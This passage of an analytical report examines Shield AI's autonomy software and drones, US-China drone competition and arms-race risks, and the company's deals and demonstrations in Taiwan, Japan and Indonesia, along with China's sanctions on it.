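He had a point about missiles. The Belfer Center counts the DF-17, which carries a hypersonic glide vehicle, among the weapons that could reach American forces in a war over Taiwan. But the Tesla comparison works badly for drones, where China has the old carmaker's strength in volume and the United States is the one hoping to win with software. (Tesla has since had trouble of its own with Chinese volume: BYD overtook it in sales of battery-electric cars in 2025.)

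Brandon Tseng's more recent version is easier to defend. He told Masters of Scale that what matters is the rate of innovation, not being in first place, and that China is iterating much faster and could at some point overtake the United States. He cited several data points, but some are classified, so outsiders cannot check them. There is more public evidence of American slowness than of Chinese speed, partly because the Pentagon announces its deadlines and the PLA rarely does.

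At the AFA panel, Ryan Tseng suggested measuring speed in two parts: how fast developers can create a new software capability, and how fast the armed forces can then field it. Shield AI and General Atomics had done well on the first part, putting autonomy software on an MQ-20, a jet-powered drone, in three months. They spent the first month deciding whether to do it, and Shield AI's share of the work cost about $100,000. Fielding is harder because it involves training, secure ways of distributing software and many more people who can block it.

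The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which had until August 2025 to field its thousands of systems, was a test of both. By the end of 2024 it had engaged more than 500 companies and awarded contracts to over 30, according to the Belfer Center. But it appears to have delivered only hundreds of systems by the deadline. The Pentagon then handed the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Several of the systems it chose also had limited range or autonomy. Operators have to program the targets of the Switchblade 600, an attack drone, before launch. The C-100 quadcopter has a range of little more than 10 kilometres.

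The Air Force has gone further with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider* (Singsit, 2026) reported in February that Shield AI would supply software for the programme. Brandon Tseng says Hivemind has flown on one of the aircraft, Anduril's YFQ-44A. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded a production contract for autonomy software on these jets. The contract is stronger evidence of progress than any demonstration, because the Air Force is now paying to use the software, not just test it, though it doesn't show that any squadrons are ready for war.

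The X-BAT, Shield AI's own combat jet, is further behind. Satam (2026), in *X-BAT Accelerating Toward First Flight with New Funding*, put the announced investment at $400 million, including new money from the US Navy. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Doubles Down On X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Development*, called the schedule for making it operational extremely ambitious. *Prototype X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Unveiled* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the company had unveiled a prototype by 3 November, and Aviation Week's *Shield AI’s X-Bat Moves Toward First Flight* reported that a first flight was planned before the end of the year.

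The X-BAT had not flown by 7 December. Newdick and Seck (2026) reported in *X-BAT VTOL “Fighter” Drone Nears First Flight* that the company had started the engine at its test site in Kansas, would fly the aircraft on a tether first and expected free flight in February or March 2027. A delay of a few months is normal for a new aircraft, and Brandon Tseng expects the tests to lead to changes in the software and perhaps the hardware. Like the Chinese exhibits, the X-BAT is real, but no armed force can use it yet.

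Brandon Tseng's forecasts suggest a long contest. He expects every modern military to proclaim a million-drone force within five years, but autonomous systems to be everywhere in defence only by 2040 to 2045. A lead in 2026 does not guarantee a lead then. An American lead may also come too late for the danger that worries him most. American officials often say that the PLA wants to be capable of invading Taiwan by 2027, a date the Belfer Center uses for planning rather than as a prediction. Anything meant to deter an attack that soon has to be in service already, or very nearly.

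### The arms-race objection

An American lead could also speed up the competition it is supposed to win. In a security dilemma, one country arms for defence, its rival feels less safe and arms too, and both can end up in more danger. The Belfer Center expects Replicator to have this effect. China could respond to American autonomous weapons by building its own, developing defences against them, or adding conventional ships and missiles. In its study, the Center warns that the race could favour Beijing because of its industrial capacity, commercial drone industry, lower costs and "consistent disregard for international law".

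The same study calls fully autonomous weapons necessary for the American defence of Taiwan. There is no contradiction, because a weapon can be necessary once a war has started and still make that war more likely. The study recommends fielding the weapons rapidly and responsibly, which is sensible but doesn't settle how many a government should build or when it should stop.

China would probably build autonomous weapons even if the United States held back. Its drone industry developed by serving civilian customers, the war in Ukraine has given every army a reason to want drones, and the Belfer Center expects autonomous weapons to become central to any Chinese operation against Taiwan. American programmes are more likely to affect how quickly China builds these weapons and which kinds it chooses. The PLA has an especially strong reason to invest in counter-drone weapons, which would reduce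 the value of any American lead.

The type of weapon also matters, because a security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and each side can tell which the other is preparing for. Short-range drones on Taiwan's beaches threaten little besides a landing force. But Brandon Tseng says the X-BAT will do the work of fighters and bombers. Chinese planners would have to assume that an aircraft able to bomb an invasion fleet in port might bomb the port as well.

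Brandon Tseng came closest to answering the objection when Masters of Scale asked him whether the defence industry benefits from global unrest. He accepted that the industry can be "very cat-and-mouse", with each side building a better missile because the other has built one, but compared this to competition between mobile phone makers. He argued that the competition drives innovation and that its purpose is to deter war. He did not answer the part of the objection that better weapons could make rivals more likely to attack each other, a risk that competition between phone makers does not carry.

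He also said that a Chinese announcement of a 100-million-drone army "would terrify the U.S.," and concluded that America must be prepared. Beijing could draw the same conclusion from the million-drone American force that he expects Washington to announce. Deterrence requires some fear, but a frightened government may build more weapons, or attack before its position gets worse.

### The case for negotiated limits

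If the Belfer Center is right about who would win a long race, Washington has a good reason to negotiate while it still leads in software, and Beijing may prefer to wait for the same reason. So far they have little to build on. The United States led a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which 54 states had endorsed by March 2024, but it is not binding and China has not joined. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is much narrower, but it shows that the two governments can agree on something in this area.

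Limits on autonomous weapons would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count warheads, and missile silos are visible in satellite images, but a drone that needs human permission to attack may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting. Ryan Tseng wants armed forces to be able to change software within 24 hours, so an inspector's report could be out of date by the next day.

Rules about behaviour look more practical than limits on the number of weapons. The two countries could agree, for example, to keep armed drones a certain distance from each other's ships, or not to give them standing permission to fire during a blockade. Each side could check at sea whether the other was following at least the first rule, and neither would have to give up weapons it thinks it needs.

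Brandon Tseng's position would support a stricter rule. He told Masters of Scale that the decision to use lethal force is "100% a human decision", and described this as the policy of Shield AI, the Pentagon and NATO. Pentagon policy is looser. It defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and requires senior officials to approve them before development and fielding. A treaty that required a person to choose every target would go beyond what the United States has accepted, and would rule out some of the weapons the Belfer Center considers necessary.

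### How many weapons would be enough

Deterrence by denial requires the United States to have enough weapons to stop a landing, which is far fewer than it would need to outnumber China's drones. The Belfer Center counts 153 major Chinese surface warships, and the 63 vehicle ferries bring the total to 216. Suppose each ship took three hits to stop, and three-quarters of the weapons that got past Chinese defences hit. The defenders would need roughly 2,900 weapons if those defences stopped 70% of them, and about 8,600 if they stopped 90%.

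The true figure could be well above this, because the count leaves out smaller landing craft and many other civilian ships, China would destroy some of the weapons before they were launched, and a large warship might survive many hits from small warheads. Still, stopping an invasion fleet would likely take thousands or tens of thousands of capable, long-range weapons, not millions. China could therefore keep its enormous lead in small drones and still be unable to protect its fleet. But the Hoover Institution says American and European producers cannot yet make high-capability drones by the thousands, and better software would not help Taiwan much if it had too few weapons to run it on.

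## Shield AI's work with Taiwan and other Indo-Pacific partners

If Taiwan had enough autonomous weapons of its own, its defence would depend less on whether the United States decided to fight. The weapons would already be on the island when an attack began, while American reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific, probably under fire. Japan and other neighbours could strengthen deterrence, because China would then have to plan against several forces that can each find and hit ships.

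There is a case for arming allies and partners as well as seeking an American lead. Oriana Skylar Mastro judges that Taiwan cannot defend itself without direct American intervention, which limits what arming it can achieve. But if Taiwan could hold out for weeks rather than days, Washington would have time to decide whether to intervene, and Beijing could not count on a quick victory.

Brandon Tseng made this case in written remarks to 自由時報 in September 2026, saying that the greatest victory is to win without fighting. To him, that means giving forces the tools to deter a conflict before it starts. Ryan Tseng's role is less clear. According to CSIS, his job includes strategic partnerships abroad, so he may well have worked on the agreements with Taiwan. But the announcements of the 2026 demonstrations and deliveries there quote Brandon Tseng and other colleagues.

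### AI pilots built in Taiwan

In 2025, Shield AI opened an office in the Taipei 101 tower and signed a teaming agreement with Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation (AIDC), a Taiwanese aircraft maker. AIDC plans to make maintenance parts for Shield AI's drones in Taiwan, according to Taiwan News.

On 11 February 2026 Shield AI signed a contract with the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology (NCSIST), which develops weapons for the Taiwanese state. Shield AI (2026) said that NCSIST would use Hivemind to produce its own AI pilots. According to *Taiwan’s Thunder Tiger Demonstrates Autonomous USV Teaming With Shield AI’s Hivemind*, by the defence news site Quwa, NCSIST gets a development kit for writing AI pilots for Taiwanese aircraft and a ready-made version of Hivemind for some of its other unmanned systems.

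The first result came in August, when Shield AI (2026) announced that NCSIST's engineers had put AI pilots on three Mighty Hornet III drones in under three months. These small aircraft have 3D-printed frames, take off vertically and then cruise on wings. Hivemind launched them, gave each its own area to search and landed them. One had to work around a no-fly zone inside its area. This work completed the original contract, and NCSIST then signed a larger one.

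The training may matter more than the flight, because Taiwan would need people on the island who can update the software during a war. NCSIST's president, Li Shihchiang, said that Taiwanese engineers now had the confidence to use Hivemind on their own. If he is right, that removes one of the plan's more serious weaknesses, though fixing a fault during a war is much harder than preparing a demonstration with Shield AI's engineers present. The three drones also stayed in contact throughout, so the flight did not test how they would coordinate if jamming cut their links.

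RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that NCSIST had also signed a memorandum with another American company, Auterion, for software to run swarms.

### Two boats in Dapeng Bay

Thunder Tiger, a Taiwanese maker of drones and boats, signed a memorandum of understanding with Shield AI on 13 May 2026. Shield AI (2026) said the companies would put Hivemind on Thunder Tiger's uncrewed boats, and later on its other products. They would test it in simulation, then with real control hardware connected to a simulation, then on the water. Brandon Tseng said the aim was to get Taiwan's defence ministry "the asymmetric capabilities needed to deter conflict".

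The demonstration took place on 29 July in Dapeng Bay, a lagoon in Pingtung County in southern Taiwan. It used two boats, a SeaShark 600 and a larger SeaShark 800. Hivemind split the search area and sent one boat to each half. When the first boat detected the target, a vessel with people on board, it passed the information to the second, which planned a route to intercept it. The boats then escorted the vessel out of the area without a human steering them. They used radar, cameras and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position.

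The July demonstration was an advance on Thunder Tiger's earlier work. In November 2025 the company ran six boats from one control station in the same bay, but a person chose their formations. In July the Hivemind software planned the search and divided the work. Shield AI (2026) called it Hivemind's first demonstration of teamwork between vehicles on water. Fitting the software to the boats took about six weeks.

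The search was easy because the test area was small. Quwa put it at roughly two square kilometres. A SeaShark 800 at its advertised top speed of 50 knots would cross a square of that size, about 1.4 kilometres wide, in less than a minute. A strip one kilometre wide across the narrowest part of the Taiwan Strait is 65 times as large as the test area. Shield AI's Maximilian Chen, who handles government relations in Asia, told reporters that five boats with Hivemind could cover up to 8.3 times their combined search area, but a test with two boats in a small lagoon cannot confirm that.

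Neither Shield AI nor Quwa reports any jamming, weapons or resistance from the target. AIS is unreliable for tracking a hostile ship, which can switch off its transmitter or broadcast a false identity. AIS also takes its positions from satellite navigation. The target vessel left when the boats escorted it, but a Chinese coast guard ship of several thousand tonnes might ignore a 2.7-tonne SeaShark 800. The strait in winter is far rougher than a lagoon, and Shield AI lists the open ocean and larger teams as possible future work.

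### V-BATs and daily pressure

China puts pressure on Taiwan every day without starting a war, for instance by sending coast guard ships into waters that Taiwan patrols. Strategists call this the grey zone. In a conversation with the German Marshall Fund, Brandon Tseng discussed grey-zone pressure and the use of drones in a blockade. His company, Shield AI, has also sold Taiwan a product for dealing with this pressure.

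Taiwan's coast guard chose the V-BAT in July 2026 after a competition, and displayed its first aircraft at the Port of Taipei on 7 October. It will receive twelve over several months, according to Naval News' *Shield AI Delivers First V-BAT to Taiwan Coast Guard* (2026), which reprints the company's release. Crews will fly them from ships for surveillance, coastal patrols and law enforcement. Brandon Tseng said this would help keep the strait safe from "illegal activity and hostile actors" and give Taiwan the sovereignty it needs to protect its waters.

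A V-BAT can fly for more than 12 hours, so two flying alternate shifts could keep one in the air around the clock. Twelve could therefore watch at most six places continuously, and probably three or four allowing for repairs and bad weather. That would greatly help a coast guard that has to decide each day which intrusions to meet with a ship.

Brandon Tseng cites as evidence that V-BATs helped the US Coast Guard intercept more than 100,000 pounds (about 45 tonnes) of narcotics in a year. But smuggling depends on avoiding detection, and China may not mind being watched. In a blockade, V-BATs could track the ships enforcing it and help merchant vessels find gaps, but they could not force a way through.

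Taiwan's navy is interested too. O'Connor, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Weekly Arms Update*, describe reported plans for its next class of warship to have two hangars, one for a helicopter and one for a drone. The V-BAT is reportedly the design reference, which is far short of an order.

### Parts from outside China

Drones that depend on Chinese parts are a weak basis for deterring China, since Beijing could cut off the parts before or during a war. Taiwan markets itself as the home of a "non-red" supply chain, one with no Chinese parts. Such a supply chain also fits Brandon Tseng's view that the United States needs its partners' factories.

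Chen said on 3 September 2026, at a forum co-hosted by the industry association SEMI Taiwan, that Taiwan now supplies 16% of the materials and components in Shield AI's aircraft, up from less than 1% in 2024, and that the share could soon reach 25%. *U.S. defense firms increase Taiwan sourcing for autonomous systems* (2026), by the news service Focus Taiwan, also reported that the company had nearly ten employees on the island. That is enough to train engineers and support customers, but Shield AI is not yet a large manufacturer there.

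The growth in Taiwan's share doesn't show how much of the remaining 84% comes from China, directly or through suppliers' suppliers. Chun-Yi Lee, a Taiwan specialist at the University of Nottingham, told Domino Theory that the non-red supply chain was "ideology rather than reality". Taiwanese soldiers inspecting a delivery of Thunder Tiger's training drones found partly erased "CHN" markings on the flight-control chips. The company said that a French firm had made the chips in Europe and only packaged them in China.

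It would be more practical to concentrate on the parts that China could use to stop production. At the September forum Trent Emeneker, who used to run the Pentagon's programme for approving commercial drones, said batteries, permanent magnets and rare-earth materials are particularly hard to replace because replacing them requires new mines and refineries. Chips packaged in China are embarrassing, but other factories could start packaging them fairly quickly.

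The US government may not want a large Taiwanese supply chain either. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says President Trump may be reluctant to create new dependencies on Taiwan, given his emphasis on making weapons at home. Taiwan's factories are also within range of Chinese missiles, so they would be most useful before a war.

### Japan, Indonesia and the rest of the region

Japan's navy, the Maritime Self-Defense Force, agreed to buy several V-BATs to extend the surveillance range of its surface ships. In *Shield AI V-BAT Selected as Japan Maritime Self-Defense Force’s First Maritime ISR Platform*, Inside Unmanned Systems quoted Brandon Tseng calling Japan "critical to regional deterrence efforts". The purchase could matter in a war over Taiwan, because Japan's westernmost islands are little more than 100 kilometres away and its ships could watch the approaches from the north-east.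 Tokyo would still have to decide whether to share what it observed and whether to fight.

Fortune (2025) also named Indonesia among Shield AI's foreign partners. Indonesia has no defence treaty with the United States and avoids aligning with either Washington or Beijing. It has its own reasons to watch its waters, including Chinese fishing boats near the Natuna Islands, so a sale there is poor evidence of a coalition to defend Taiwan.

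In 2024, Shield AI also bought Sentient Vision Systems, an Australian firm whose software searches the sea surface for small objects. The Indian group JSW has agreed to build V-BATs in India, and Korea Aerospace Industries has agreed to use Hivemind.

The table shows how far the work in Taiwan, Japan and Indonesia has got.

| Country | Date | System | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | February to August 2026 | Hivemind on NCSIST drones | Contract, demonstration with three drones, larger contract |
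| Taiwan | May to July 2026 | Hivemind on Thunder Tiger boats | Memorandum, demonstration with two boats |
| Taiwan | July to October 2026 | Twelve V-BATs for the coast guard | Order, first delivery |
| Japan | By December 2025 | V-BATs for navy ships | Purchase agreed; delivery unclear |
| Indonesia | By December 2025 | V-BAT | Partner, according to Fortune; delivery unclear |

The V-BATs are surveillance aircraft, and the Hivemind projects in Taiwan have so far involved searches rather than attacks. Taiwan must find ships to sink them, but it will need other companies' weapons to attack them. Anduril, an American competitor, had delivered 291 Altius attack drones to Taiwan by March 2026, according to the Taipei Times. Those drones are more directly relevant to deterrence by denial than anything Shield AI has delivered there.

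### Taiwan's budget and its shortage of people

In June 2026, Taiwan's cabinet proposed a special budget of NT$210 billion (about $6.6 billion) that would pay for 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 unmanned surface vessels. When Quwa reported on the July demonstration, the legislature had yet to approve the money and nobody had confirmed an order for SeaSharks. Talks on an earlier and larger defence budget had stalled in April, with the opposition Kuomintang split over whether to allow NT$380 billion or NT$800 billion. Thunder Tiger asked the government for clarity after the demonstration, as Liao (2026) reported in *Thunder Tiger calls for budget clarity*.

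Thunder Tiger builds about one hull a week, and at that rate it would need 25 years to make all 1,320 boats by itself. Integrating Hivemind in six weeks saves little time if the boats take years to arrive. Thunder Tiger is fitting out another plant, and three other Taiwanese firms are competing for the work, but none of them is likely to expand much without firm orders.

Brandon Tseng says of the shortage of people that "you can't train ten million drone pilots". Taiwan's birth rate is among the lowest in the world, which partly supports his point, but each one-way attack drone does not need its own pilot, because the same person can fly another an hour later. If Taiwan used all 208,200 attack drones in a month and each pilot flew ten a day, it would need about 700 pilots, which it could easily manage.

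Autonomy would replace far more pilots in a short, concentrated attack. Launching 5,000 drones at a landing fleet within an hour could take thousands of pilots if each flight lasted most of that hour. This is a good argument for Hivemind, since a landing is what Taiwan most needs to defeat, but it applies only to piloting. People still have to store the drones, move them under fire, launch them and decide what they may attack. Emeneker warned the September forum that the training and tools for using robots in large numbers were still missing, Focus Taiwan reported.

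### China's sanctions on Shield AI

China has penalised Shield AI three times. On 5 December 2024 it froze any assets that Shield AI and 12 other American companies had in China and banned Chinese organisations and individuals from dealing with them. The *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military Companies and Senior Executives* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, cited a new American arms sale to Taiwan as the reason. It also named six executives, but neither of the Tsengs.

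In April 2025, during the tariff dispute with Washington, China's commerce ministry put Shield AI and five other firms on its "unreliable entity list", which bars companies from trading with China or making new investments there. The ministry accused the six of selling arms to Taiwan or cooperating with it on military technology, according to the state news agency Xinhua in *China adds 6 US firms to unreliable entity list* (2025). China lifted the measures that August to implement an agreement from trade talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2025).

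The latest penalty came on 22 June 2026, when China's finance ministry banned government purchases of products from 46 American entities, including Shield AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), thought this was probably a response to the Pentagon's longer list of "Chinese military companies" and noted that trade in defence goods was already minimal. Ten other American companies received a harsher penalty, a ban on buying Chinese goods with both civilian and military uses.

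The direct cost to Shield AI is probably small, because it was never going to sell drones to the Chinese government. Bloomberg Government's *China Slaps Symbolic Sanctions on US Firms Over Taiwan Arms Sale* (2025) described similar measures against other companies as largely symbolic. But sanctions can hurt a company that needs Chinese parts. The American drone maker Skydio had to ration batteries after China sanctioned it in October 2024. The same risk gives Shield AI a commercial reason to buy more from Taiwan, whatever its views on deterrence.

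The sanctions also did not stop Shield AI's work in Taiwan, nearly all of which came after the first round. They show that Beijing objects to the company's business there, but not that Hivemind has made Beijing more wary of an invasion. The 2024 list included a maker of military radios as well as drone companies, and China was willing to lift the 2025 measures in return for progress on trade.
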